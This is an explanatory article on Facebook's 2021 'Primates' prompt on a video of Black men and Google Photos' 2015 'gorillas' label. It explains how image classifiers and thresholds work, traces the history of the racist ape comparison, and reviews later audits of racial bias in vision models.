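# Facebook's "Primates" Label on a Video of Black Men, 2021

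## How automatic image labels work, and the Google Photos error of 2015

In September 2021 Facebook apologised because its software had asked viewers of a Daily Mail video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The company called this an "unacceptable error" and switched off the feature behind the question, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

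In 2015, Google's photo-storage service, Google Photos, made a very similar mistake when it sorted pictures of a Black programmer's friend into a folder named "gorillas". People who worked on the software have since explained what went wrong, but to follow their explanation, readers need some idea of how a computer labels a picture.

### From picture to label

A label is a word or topic that software attaches to a photo or video to describe what it shows, such as "dog", "skyscraper" or "birthday party". The program that assigns labels is called a classifier. Engineers give it a large collection of example pictures, called training data, and a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output fits the examples. Nobody has to write a definition of a gorilla into the program. Metz (2021) explains in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that Google Photos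 used a neural network, a classifier of this kind, which could learn to recognise gorillas from thousands of gorilla photos.

The result depends on the training examples, including patterns in them that no engineer intended. Metz describes a case from 2017 at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was building a tool to detect pornography. The company trained it on thousands of images from pornography sites and thousands of innocuous ones from stock photo services. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography. Skin colour therefore helped to tell the two collections apart, and the system was learning to label Black people as pornographic. According to Metz, Deborah Raji, a young Black employee, was the only person at the company who saw the problem.

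A classifier gives a new picture a score, typically between 0 and 1, for every label it has learned. A higher score means the picture more closely matches the training pictures that carried that label. The service usually sets a threshold and can use a label only if its score is at least that high.

The engineers choose T, and the choice matters most for borderline cases. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used a rule of this sort to audit captions from two huge collections of web images. A program gave each caption separate scores for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and a caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5. One caption, a joke begging anyone who knew a certain man to make him burn his trousers, failed with scores of 0.401, 0.262 and 0.517. It would have passed with a threshold of 0.55.

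Here is an invented example for photos. Suppose that a service shows the highest-scoring label, provided that it reaches the threshold.

| Picture | "Gorilla" score | "Person" score | Label shown at T = 0.40 | Label shown at T = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at a dimly lit concert | 0.48 | 0.45 | gorilla | none |
| Gorilla behind scratched zoo glass | 0.55 | 0.21 | gorilla | none |
| Woman turning away from the camera | 0.08 | 0.57 | person | none |
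| Gorilla in full daylight | 0.94 | 0.02 | gorilla | gorilla |

The man at the concert gets the wrong label because it scores 0.03 higher than the runner-up, and the rule ignores how small that margin is. Raising the threshold to 0.60 removes this error, but it also removes the correct labels from the gorilla behind glass and the woman, so a user who searches for either will no longer find them. A man whom the classifier scores at 0.70 for "gorilla" would still be mislabeled. A higher threshold filters out low-scoring answers, but a classifier with bad training data can give a wrong answer a high score.

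A service can also set a separate threshold for each label. If only "gorilla" needs 0.90 and everything else still needs 0.40, the man at the concert becomes a "person", the woman keeps her label, and only the gorilla behind glass loses its correct label. Google made a similar repair in 2020, after its Vision AI service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand "gun" and returned "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person. Google said that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and had adjusted the confidence scores, as Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*. A service can also block a label entirely by setting its threshold above 1, which no score can reach. The classifier may still compute the score, but the user never sees the label.

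### Labelling and face recognition

Image labelling describes what an image contains. A classifier can label a picture "person" without any information about who the person is. Press reports about these incidents often shift from labelling to face recognition, which is a different task that identifies whose face is in an image.

Google Photos both grouped pictures of the same person and identified the objects in pictures, which probably encouraged people to confuse the two tasks. It grouped faces using what Google called "face models." Engadget's *Google Photos cuts out Plus to make the app we really wanted* reported that the app accurately followed the reviewer's nieces over several years as they grew, but that many of the reviewer's shoes came up as cars or buildings.

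Metz's article that tells the gorilla story also describes well-known research on software that guesses a person's sex from a photo of the face. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested commercial services and found that they got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong about 1 percent of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was about 21 percent with Microsoft's service and 35 percent with IBM's. These results are good evidence that commercial image software of the period worked worse on dark-skinned faces, but they don't measure how often a labelling system confuses a person with an ape.

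Face detection, a simpler task that only determines whether a picture contains a face, is directly relevant to the Google case.

### Why "gorilla" is a different error from "horse"

Early users of Google Photos saw many silly labels. A reporter for The New York Times (2015) wrote that the app mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and filed a picture of a friend's bloody elbow under "food". When the app labeled a photo of a dog "horse" or a photo of a Black woman "gorilla", the wrong label had received the highest score. An overall accuracy figure would count the two errors equally.

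The difference is in how people have used the comparison. Wulf Hund and Charles Mills trace its history in *Comparing black people to monkeys has a long, dark simian history*, published in The Conversation. Christian writers compared pagans to monkeys long before Europeans attached the insult to Africans. Hund and Mills give most weight to slavery, whose defenders for centuries had to explain why the people they owned were less than fully human. In 1854 the scientists Josiah Nott and George Gliddon published *Types of Mankind*, the leading American text on racial differences. Its illustrations set Black people beside chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.

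The supporting theories changed considerably over time. Some writers held that God had created separate human species, and others that apes were degenerate humans. In Lamarck's 1809 scheme, humans descended directly from apes, with Africans as the link between monkeys and Europeans. These theories contradict one another, but The Conversation's *The ape insult* notes that Europeans used all of them to justify plantation slavery and colonial rule.

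Psychologists have looked for a mental association between Black people and apes in people who would never express it. *Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) reports six studies. In the first, 121 male Stanford undergraduates saw Black faces, white faces or a meaningless drawing, flashed too briefly for them to notice consciously. They then watched line drawings of animals emerge from visual noise over 41 frames, and the researchers recorded the frame at which each student could name the animal. If Black faces bring apes to mind, students who have just seen them should recognize the apes sooner. *Not Yet Human* concludes from the full set of studies that Americans do link Black people with apes, even though most of the students seemed not to know the history of that link. The researchers also examined news coverage of real capital cases. Articles about Black convicts contained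 more ape-related language than articles about white ones, and the defendants described this way were more likely to be executed.

The first study covered only one campus, and the court finding is a correlation, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is hard to judge. The insult is still in use. Barrow and Boak (2026) reported in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash* that President Trump's social media account posted a video in February 2026 showing Barack and Michelle Obama as primates in a jungle, and that the post was deleted after both Republicans and Democrats condemned it.

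When a computer labels pictures of Black people "gorillas," it repeats an old insult, even if nobody at the company intended it. The programmer who found the folder said in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), "of all terms, of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up."

### June 2015

Google launched Photos on 28 May 2015. In *Picture this*, the head of the product, Sabharwal (2015), promised that it would organise users' pictures by "people, places, and things" without their having to tag or label any. This was the service's appeal, but it also meant that labels went directly from the classifier to users.

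On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, was half-watching an awards show when a friend's selfie turned up in his Photos app. He scrolled on and saw that the app had sorted his pictures into folders. Most of the sorting was fine. His screenshot showed sensible folders for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, and one for a graduation, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Another folder had the title "gorillas". By Metz's account it held more than 80 photos that Alciné had taken of a friend, who is Black, at a concert in Prospect Park nearly a year before. (Most of the 2015 reports say that Alciné, who is also Black, was in the pictures too.)

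Alciné might have let a single mislabeled photo go, but there were eighty. Because they showed one person on one evening, with the same face, clothes and light, they are closer to one mistake repeated eighty times than to eighty separate mistakes. They show that the failure was stable, but not how many other users it affected.

Alciné posted the screenshot on Twitter with an angry message, then asked what sample images Google had collected to get such a result. Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, replied after an hour and a half, according to The New York Times, or about two hours, according to CBS News. He wrote that this was "100% not OK" and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. A couple of hours later he announced that a fix was on the way.

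The first fix did not work. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) mentions one failed fix, and The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) mentions a couple of unsuccessful attempts to adjust the algorithm. The Telegraph also quotes part of a tweet in which Zunger referred to photos "where we failed to recognize that there was a face there at all". The first fix probably blocked the "gorilla" label only when the software detected a face, so it missed photos in which the software detected none, though Zunger did not say this explicitly.

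Google then removed the label entirely, though exactly when is unclear. WNYC reported that the company resolved the matter within 14 hours of the tweet, which would be Monday. Ars Technica's *Google dev apologizes after Photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015) dates Zunger's confirmation to Tuesday 30 June, but it also dates the discovery to Monday, so its chronology may be a day late. The New York Times reported at the time that users could no longer search their pictures for gorillas either, and called the removal temporary. When the newspaper tested the app in 2023, it still found no gorillas.

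A Google spokeswoman, Katie Watson, said that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes Zunger on two longer-term fixes: a list of words to be careful about in photos of people, and better image recognition, especially of dark-skinned faces. The list can only help once the software has detected a person in the photo. Ars Technica described the second fix as work on "facial recognition", but Google needed software that could tell Alciné's friend was human, not software that could identify her.

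### The reported cause

The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) gives the fullest explanation of the error, from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They said the training data had too few photos of Black people for the classifier to learn enough about darker skin. They also said Google missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its public release.

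This account comes from two people whom the newspaper does not name, not from a published investigation that counted the training data and retrained the classifier to see whether the error went away. It is still plausible, because it fits Zunger's remarks about dark-skinned faces and what Alciné suspected on the first evening. Alciné later compared training data to the ingredients of a lasagna, where getting them wrong early ruins the whole dish.

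A shortage of Black faces in the training data cannot fully explain some of the errors reported in 2015. Zunger also blamed obscured faces and the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting, and he said that Google had once had a problem with people of all races being tagged as dogs "for similar reasons". That May, the photo site Flickr's software tagged both a Black man and a white woman as apes, according to USA Today. Perhaps the classifiers of the time confused people with animals fairly easily whenever a face was hard to make out, and limited training data made this much more likely for Black people. The former employees' account is compatible with this explanation, but nobody has published a test that would confirm it or rule it out.

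Their point about testing also explains how the error reached the public. Alciné had made the same complaint within days. In HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As 'Gorillas'* (2015), he said that a diverse quality-assurance team could have caught the error by trying the app on themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was less hopeful about prevention. He told WNYC that a machine might need thousands or millions of examples to learn which mistakes are offensive, and that companies using such systems have to accept that there will be mistakes.

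A later episode at Google gives Alciné's view some support. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times in 2023 that the company's Nest home-security camera, which used AI to tell familiar visitors from strangers, had also mistaken some Black people for animals. Google found the error in internal testing and fixed it before any customer had the product.

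## The Facebook prompt of September 2021 and the company's response

Facebook appears to have learned of its error from a former employee, who had heard about it from a friend. The friend had just watched a video that the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, had posted on Facebook more than a year earlier.

### The video

The Daily Mail posted the video on 27 June 2020 under the title "White man calls cops on black men at marina". Mediaite's *Facebook Apologizes for AI Labeling Video of Black Men* describes it as a montage of Black men in confrontations with police officers and white civilians. The video seems to consist of two clips.

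The first clip comes from a marina in Stamford, Connecticut, on a Saturday earlier that month. According to Associated Press' *White man called police on Black and Hispanic men at marina*, five men, one of them a Bridgeport police officer, had brought a boat to the ramp on a trailer. A white man told them they could not launch it because they had no slip there, as he did. In the clip he appears to phone the police and complain that "a bunch of Black men" are harassing him. The five men said he had also sprayed an irritating chemical at them, and a bystander's photo shows him pointing a spray can. The men had been celebrating a birthday, according to NBC New York's *White Man Charged for Bigotry, Bias After Calling Police on Black Men*. The caller later turned himself in to face bias charges and an accusation of making a false report.

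The second clip is harder to identify, but it probably shows a separate event in which police arrested a Black man at his home. Scroll.in's *Facebook apologises for feature labelling black men as 'primates' in a video* (2021) describes a white man's complaint that led to this arrest. That account probably combines the two clips, since the Associated Press mentions no arrest of any of the five men at the marina.

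As far as anyone has reported, the video showed no animals that could have confused the software. The news agency AFP reported that it "had nothing to do with monkeys, chimpanzees or gorillas", in a story Inquirer published as *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'* (2021).

### 1 to 3 September 2021

At the time, Facebook showed some viewers a topic recommendation prompt, an automatic question about whether they wanted to keep seeing videos on a named topic. It appeared after the video ended, according to Associated Press' *Facebook sorry for 'primates' label on video of Black men* (2021). Software had to label the video with a topic before Facebook could show the prompt. A service can use such labels to choose what to show next without users ever seeing them, but this prompt displayed the label. The words "keep seeing" also implied that the viewer had just watched a video about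 primates.

Darci Groves, a content design manager who had left Facebook that summer after four years, posted her friend's screenshot of the prompt on Twitter on Thursday 2 September. "A friend got this prompt yesterday," she wrote, which dates it to Wednesday 1 September. She called the prompt "egregious" and asked her friends at Facebook to escalate the matter.

Groves also posted the screenshot in a product feedback forum for current and former employees. A product manager for Facebook Watch, the company's video service, replied that the prompt was "unacceptable" and the company was "looking into the root cause", according to The Root's *Facebook Says 'Unacceptable' AI Error Led to Video of Black Man*, which quotes The New York Times.

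The Times first reported the story on Friday 3 September, along with Facebook's apology. Facebook announced the same day that it had turned off the entire topic recommendation feature. This was about two days after the friend saw the prompt and one day after the tweet.

Most other outlets rewrote the Times story, and several got the date of the video wrong. A photo caption in the Associated Press story dates the incident to June 2021, and *Facebook Apologizes For AI Labeling Black Men As 'Primates' In Video Gaffe* (Heah, 2021) gives the same month for the upload. The German news agency dpa made a larger error. It reported, in a story the South China Morning Post published as *Facebook apologises after AI labels video with black men 'about primates'*, that the Daily Mail had published the clip "earlier this week". Groves wrote in her tweet that the video was more than a year old, so all three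 dates are wrong.

*Incident 113*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 27 June 2020 as the date of the incident, which is when the Daily Mail uploaded the video. A second set of fields further down gives an estimate of August 2021. That is much closer, though the earliest sighting with a firm date is the friend's, on 1 September. Anyone who relied on the main date would conclude that Facebook had left the prompt running for fourteen months, and there is no evidence for that.

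### What Facebook conceded and what it left out

In similar statements to several news organisations, Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever called the prompt "clearly an unacceptable error" and apologised "to anyone who may have seen these offensive recommendations". She said Facebook had disabled the entire feature "as soon as we realized this was happening" so that it could investigate the cause and prevent a repeat. A representative also told BBC News that the recommendation was "an algorithmic error" and did not reflect the content of the video (*Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*).

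The apology was fairly complete. Facebook accepted that the label was wrong and offensive, and did not try to blame the Daily Mail or its users. But "algorithmic error" explains very little. It was already obvious that software had picked the topic, and the phrase doesn't identify which program did so or whether it was reacting to the pictures, the sound or the title. Twitter had been more specific. In May 2021, BBC News notes in the same article, it admitted to racial bias in its "saliency algorithm", the program that cropped image previews.

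Facebook apologized to anyone who "may have seen" the prompt, but it never said how many people had seen it or when it first appeared. The video had nearly 10 million views, according to TheBlaze's *Facebook apologizes for mislabeling video of black men as 'primates'*, but this figure includes everyone who had watched it since June 2020, and Facebook did not say what share of them got the prompt. News reports refer to "users" in the plural, but the only sighting they describe in any detail is the one in Groves's screenshot.

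The shutdown went further than Google's repair in 2015, which removed a single label. It also did less harm to Facebook's product, because users lost only an occasional question about their tastes, whereas Google Photos would have lost much of its appeal without labels. Switching off the question does not necessarily change the label behind it. Facebook did not say whether its software still filed the video under "Primates" or still used that topic to decide what to show people next.

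The outcome of the investigation is unclear. Facebook may have published a result, but the coverage found so far includes neither a result nor an announcement that the feature came back. Five months after the incident, the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) still described the root-cause analysis as under way, but that passage summarises the original Times article and does not show whether the work was still going on. The AI Incident Database lists the Times article as its only report on the incident.

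### "Humans are primates"

Some readers thought Facebook had nothing to apologise for. The first comment under *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labeled Black Men 'Primates'*, a discussion page on the technology news site Slashdot, reads "Humans *are* primates". This is zoologically correct, since humans are one of more than 500 primate species.

In Facebook's software, "Primates" did not have its biological meaning, which includes humans. If it had, the topic would have fit every video of people on the site, and a large share of users would have seen the same prompt. Nobody reported that. A topic is useful for recommending videos only if it applies to some videos and not others, and someone who asks for more videos about primates expects monkeys and apes. Facebook said that the label did not match the video, and did not argue that it was correct because humans are primates.

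A few Slashdot commenters had a better objection, that it was unclear which people in the video the software was reacting to, or whether it was reacting to people at all. The video also shows white people, and one commenter who watched it thought they were on screen at least as much as the Black men.

Nobody can tell from one screenshot whether the men's skin colour led the software to apply the label. To find out, someone would have to run the same software on many similar videos, some showing mostly Black people and some mostly white people, and compare how often "Primates" came up. If the rates were about equal, skin colour would be an unlikely explanation. Facebook had the software and videos to do this, but outsiders could not run the software or see the topics it had attached to other videos.

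That leaves the cause open, but it doesn't make the prompt less offensive. Facebook showed the word "Primates" to people who had just watched a video with "black men" in its title. Another commenter argued that dehumanisation requires intent, which software does not have. This may be a fair point about blame, but it has little to do with how a Black viewer would read the prompt. Birhane and colleagues discuss the old ape comparison alongside the stereotype of Black men as criminals. Both came up with the Daily Mail's video, whose first clip shows a man reporting a group of Black and Hispanic men to the police after they had brought a boat to a public park.

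### Groves's criticism and Facebook's record

Groves told the Times that the prompt was "horrifying and egregious". She said a series of missteps suggested that dealing with racial problems was not a priority for Facebook's leaders, and that the company "can't keep making these mistakes and then saying, 'I'm sorry.'"

Lever said that Facebook had improved its AI, but that "it's not perfect" and there was more progress to make. This doesn't really answer Groves. Both could be right, because Groves was talking about what the leadership cared about, while Lever was talking about how well the technology worked.

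Other employees had said something like this before Groves. In November 2018 Mark Luckie, who worked with influencers from underrepresented groups, sent a memo to all 33,606 of his colleagues shortly before he left. It began "Facebook has a black people problem", according to Stampler (2018), in *'Facebook Has a Black People Problem,' Former Employee Wrote in Internal Memo*. In June 2020 staff walked out because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not act against inflammatory posts by President Trump. TechCentral's *'A betrayal': Early Facebook staffers denounce Zuckerberg* (2020) reported that nearly three dozen early employees then called his decision "cowardly" in an open letter.

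The Times story about the prompt also mentioned the walkout, a civil rights audit of the company, and the share of its employees who were Black. This background helps explain why Groves saw a pattern, but it is weak evidence about the software, since a dispute over a president's posts has no obvious connection to how a program labels videos. The make-up of the staff could matter more if it affected who tested the feature before release, but nobody has reported who tested it.

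In July 2020, Facebook had announced an "inclusive product council" and a new equity team at Instagram, which it owns. Part of their job was to examine whether the company's algorithms were racially biased. Neither Facebook nor the press said in September 2021 whether either group had looked at the topic prompts.

A few months before the incident, Facebook released a collection of more than 40,000 videos of 3,000 paid actors to help developers deal with bias. The actors gave their age and gender, and Facebook hired professionals to light the scenes and label skin tones. Developers can use the collection to check whether a program makes more mistakes on darker skin. Engadget's *Facebook AI mislabels video of Black men as 'Primates' content* concluded that the collection "clearly wasn't enough" to solve the company's problem. That may be right, but it assumes that someone had tried the collection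 on the topic software. If nobody had, the incident is not evidence of whether the collection was any good.

### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

Some of the coverage also mentioned a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Elisa Jillson wrote it for the agency's business blog on 19 April 2021, according to K&L Gates' *FTC Issues New Guidance Warning That Bias In Artificial Intelligence Could Create* (2021). TheBlaze quoted its statement that companies should hold themselves accountable "or be ready for the FTC to do it for you".

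The warning has less to do with Facebook's prompt than this suggests. The FTC post deals mainly with decisions that can deny people something tangible, such as credit, housing, a job or insurance. Two of the three laws it cites apply only to decisions of that kind. The third, the FTC Act, is broader, and the post gives the sale or use of "racially biased algorithms" as an example of what that law forbids. But the FTC can challenge a practice as unfair under the act only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. An insulting question at the end of a video would be hard to challenge on those grounds.

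The post mentions the FTC's earlier allegation that Facebook misled users about its face recognition by telling them they could opt in, then using their photos by default. It also cites a 2019 case that the Department of Housing and Urban Development brought against Facebook over what the FTC calls "digital redlining", the use of traits such as race to decide which consumers to target.

The post's practical advice fits the incident better than its legal threat does. The FTC wrote that companies should test an algorithm for racial discrimination before they use it and periodically afterwards. It said they should also let outsiders inspect their data or source code, because independent researchers had found racial bias in a widely discussed healthcare algorithm. The agency has since withdrawn the post along with more than 300 others. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from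 the Biden administration* reported that the blog had no posts left from between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025.

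## What may have caused the label, and what later tests of image models found

The FTC had advised letting outsiders inspect such software, but nobody has reported that Facebook allowed this for its topic software, so every explanation of the "Primates" label is a hypothesis. Researchers have since tested other image models, including some that Facebook trained, for the same kind of mistake.

### What Facebook had built by 2021

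By 2021 Facebook's researchers had published at least two ways of training image models on Instagram photos. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) describes both. One model learned from 3.6 billion public photos and treated users' hashtags as the correct labels. Facebook's researchers kept only the 27,000 hashtags that matched English nouns in a lexical database. The other model, SEER, learned from a billion randomly chosen Instagram photos without labels, by grouping pieces of images that looked alike.

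Both models work on still images, but a company can label a video by running such a model on individual frames. The company can also use the title, the comments or what viewers watch next. Nobody outside Facebook knows which of these produced the prompt.

### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that a visual classifier confused the men in the video with apes. Someone with access to the software could test this by running it on the frames without the title or comments, and then on copies that differ only in skin tone.

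In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes a small test. A Berlin lawyer had noticed that his iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". When Kayser-Bril lightened the skin of the cartoon characters in one of these pictures, the label disappeared. Google's image service labelled the darker version "Mammal" but not the lighter one, and darkening the skin of other cartoon characters usually had a similar effect. Apple's software put both versions under "People", so a classifier can recognize a person and still add an animal label. However, the test used drawings, and an iPhone had also filed a white colleague's children under "Animal". According to The New York Times, Google's Nest camera made a similar mistake with real people.

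Unbalanced training data, the reported cause of the Google Photos error, could explain this mistake. To check, Facebook would have to count the people of each skin tone in its training photos, add photos of people with underrepresented skin tones, retrain the classifier and see whether the error went away. Incorrect labels could also have caused the mistake. The hashtag model used Instagram users' hashtags as labels, so if someone had put an ape hashtag on a photo of a Black person, the model would have learned from it as a correct example, but nobody has published a count of such photos.

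A third possibility is that the topic did not come from the pictures. Insults comparing Black people to apes are common enough online that software processing the comments under a video about Black men and the police might have picked up the topic there. Or the people who watched this video might also have watched a lot of videos about monkeys. In either case, the label would disappear if Facebook removed the comments or viewing records responsible from the calculation, but would remain if the pictures were replaced with a blank screen. Better training photos would not fix this kind of error.

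The last hypothesis is that Facebook had no list of topics that its software should never offer after a video of people. This would explain why users saw the label, but not where it came from. It is the easiest of the four hypotheses to believe because users did see the label, so either Facebook had no such list or the list failed to block it. Facebook's internal records would show which of these happened.

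More than one of these hypotheses could be true. Kayser-Bril writes that nobody can identify the precise causes at Apple and Google without an independent audit, and the same is true of Facebook. The published tests are relevant mainly to the first two hypotheses, because researchers can download image models but not Facebook's viewing records or its lists of forbidden topics.

### The first tests, 2021 and 2022

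OpenAI published one of the first such tests in 2021, on its own model CLIP. CLIP is a vision-language model that learns from images paired with text and can then compare a picture with any words. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes a list of possible labels, and the model picks the one that best matches the picture. A different list can therefore give a very different result.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper on CLIP, says that the training pairs came from the internet and were "unfiltered and uncurated", and that the model learned many social biases from them. For the audit, OpenAI took 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced by race. The list of labels combined ordinary descriptions of race and sex with seven degrading ones: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious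 person".

CLIP gave one of the four animal labels to about 14 percent of the Black people and to fewer than 8 percent of every other group. (*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) gives 14 percent as the rate for all seven labels, but OpenAI's figure covers only the animal labels.) OpenAI also tried adding the label "child" without changing the model, and far fewer photos of children then got an animal or crime label because a better label was available.

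In February 2022, five months after the Facebook prompt, Goyal and colleagues at Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, proposed a standard test for what they call harmful label associations. These occur when a model gives a picture of a person a label that is offensive or derogatory, or that reinforces a stereotype. Their example is the Google Photos error rather than the Facebook one.

The label "gorilla" is hard to judge from a list of labels alone. Researchers who earlier removed unsafe labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of training pictures, kept it because it is the right label for a gorilla. It does harm only when software attaches it to a person, so checking for that harm requires looking at the label and the picture together.

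The researchers used 2,982 face images from the video collection Facebook had released before the incident, and about 43,500 pictures of people cropped from everyday photos. They counted a picture as a harmful association if any of its five highest-scoring labels scored at least 0.1 and was on a list that included "ape", "gorilla", "swine" and "prison".

On the face images, models trained with labels, either ImageNet's or Instagram hashtags, made more of these errors than models trained without labels, and their results differed more between groups. On the everyday photos, models trained on Instagram were among the worst, whether or not they had learned from hashtags, mainly because they often gave people animal labels. Training on more Instagram photos improved the results, but a model trained without labels on the much smaller ImageNet did at least as well as the best Instagram model. This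 suggests that the content of the training data matters more than the amount.

This may be the closest published evidence to the Facebook case, because both the models and the photos were Facebook's. It shows that the company's image models could mistake people for animals, which makes the first hypothesis more plausible. But the everyday photos had no skin-tone information, so the researchers could not tell whether Black people got more of the animal labels. They also present the rates only in charts, without exact figures. There is also no evidence linking these models to the prompt.

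### Meta's study of 2024

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, tested three sizes of CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, on faces cropped from two sets of videos of paid participants. The newer set provided 26,358 face crops of 5,567 people in seven countries. The researchers used the 1,000 standard ImageNet labels and added two, "people" and "face".

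CLIP gave harmful labels to 72.9 percent of the people with the darkest skin and 21.6 percent of those with the lightest. These figures seem to be averages over several models. The rates for BLIP-2 were 44.5 and 6.7 percent. The most common harmful labels from the largest CLIP model were primates, followed by "pig" and "cockroach".

The scoring rule does not support reading this result as evidence that CLIP labels nearly three-quarters of dark-skinned people as apes. A picture counted as harmful if at least three of its top five labels were on a list of 20 harmful labels, 18 of them primates, from "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" to "siamang" and "titi". Only "people" and "face" counted as human. Even if a model ranked both of those first, three places remained, enough for a harmful majority. The primate names also resemble one another, so a face that matches one of them fairly well will probably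 match several.

Three invented examples show what the rule does:

| Top five labels, highest score first | Harmful labels | Counted as harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| face, people, sweatshirt, lipstick, macaque | 1 | no |
| face, people, gorilla, chimpanzee, siamang | 3 | yes |
| gorilla, face, people, sunglasses, sweatshirt | 1 | no |

A service that showed only the highest-scoring label would handle the second picture correctly, yet the study would count it as harmful. The third picture is an example of the Google Photos error, and the study would miss it. Overall, the rule probably inflates the rates a great deal, because there were so few human labels to fill the list. The study also charts the results for the highest-scoring label alone, which would be more useful here, but its text doesn't discuss them or give the rates.

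The comparison between groups is more reliable because the same labels and rule applied to everyone. The rule alone therefore cannot explain why people with the darkest skin got harmful labels about 3.4 times as often from CLIP and 6.6 times as often from BLIP-2. The abstract rounds these figures up to "4-7x". The skin-tone gap ran in the same direction in every model, but the gap between men and women did not. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5 percent of cisgender women and 27.5 percent of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 gave them to more of the men.

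Bad lighting in a single video also probably doesn't fully explain the results, because 245 people got harmful labels in all of their videos. Face masks sharply reduced the rate of harmful labels, so the models may have been responding to the mouth and nose. The participants differed in more than skin tone, and a different list of labels could make the gap larger or smaller.

The researchers conclude that BLIP-2's disparity is more than twice as bad as CLIP's, even though BLIP-2 does better on standard tests. This is true of the ratio between the groups, but BLIP-2 was less likely than CLIP to give a person with very dark skin a harmful label, and the difference between the groups was 38 percentage points for BLIP-2 and 51 for CLIP. BLIP-2 also gave its harmful labels low scores, so requiring a minimum score would remove many of them. Larger versions of CLIP gave theirs higher scores.

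### Why other tests found almost no ape labels

A year earlier, *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of choosing training data, had repeated OpenAI's test on its own best models. They labelled faces as non-human at most 0.1 percent of the time in any group. Some of these models had been trained on photos with blurred faces. They made other mistakes, such as classifying about a fifth of the Black men as women.

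Birhane and colleagues tested 14 models in 2024, all built like CLIP but trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. They used studio portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts, and added just one label, "human being", to OpenAI's seven degrading ones. The scores for the animal labels were close to zero in every model, and fell further when the training data grew from 400 million pairs to 2 billion. (One sentence in the paper says that the models chose the animal labels for these people, but the scores contradict it.)

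However, in their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues found that the largest of these models labeled 14 percent of the Black men "criminal" when trained on the smaller collection and 77.4 percent when trained on the larger one. In the 2024 study, smaller models instead used "criminal" less often for Black men as the data grew.

These results may be consistent with Meta's, because the tests used different labels. Meta's list included 18 primates and no criminals. In the LAION tests, if "human being" was a poor match for an image, a model could still assign "suspicious person", which at least contains the word "person". OpenAI's CLIP often assigned that label, and gave nearly 87 percent of the 597 people one of the degrading labels. The 2023 audit warns that changing the labels could reverse its results, even if the only change were to replace "human being" with a synonym.

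No single percentage from these tests therefore shows how often a product would make the error. Even a very low rate could matter in a large service. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, software that labelled a million faces would label a thousand of them as something other than human.

### Evidence from the training data

If models learn the ape comparison from their training data, the comparison should appear in that data. The 2023 audit looked at captions in LAION and printed six that contained the word "gorilla" and that a program had flagged as hateful. The paper presents them as examples of how such collections dehumanise Black people, but they are weak evidence. Most are pornographic or come from internet jokes, and none clearly describes a Black person in the picture. One is a long string of political tags that happens to include both "gorilla" and Michelle Obama's name. The six examples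 also don't show how common such captions are.

The audit's broader count is more reliable. Its test flagged 0.298 percent of 3.2 million captions sampled from the smaller collection as hateful, targeted or aggressive speech, and 0.344 percent of 12.8 million sampled from the larger one.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find people throughout the smaller collection and label the perceived sex and race of nearly 200 million of them. People labeled Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related and negative content more often than their numbers would predict. The race labels are rough, but two human annotators' labels matched each other only slightly more often than they matched the software's.

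The researchers then compared the data with models trained on it. How often men and women appeared alongside particular words predicted 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias. This is good evidence that models pick up associations from their data, which supports the second hypothesis in a general way. But a similar calculation for race and the names of apes would be a much better test of what may have happened at Facebook. It would require Facebook's own training data, since nobody has connected LAION to the topic software.

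### Models of 2025 and 2026

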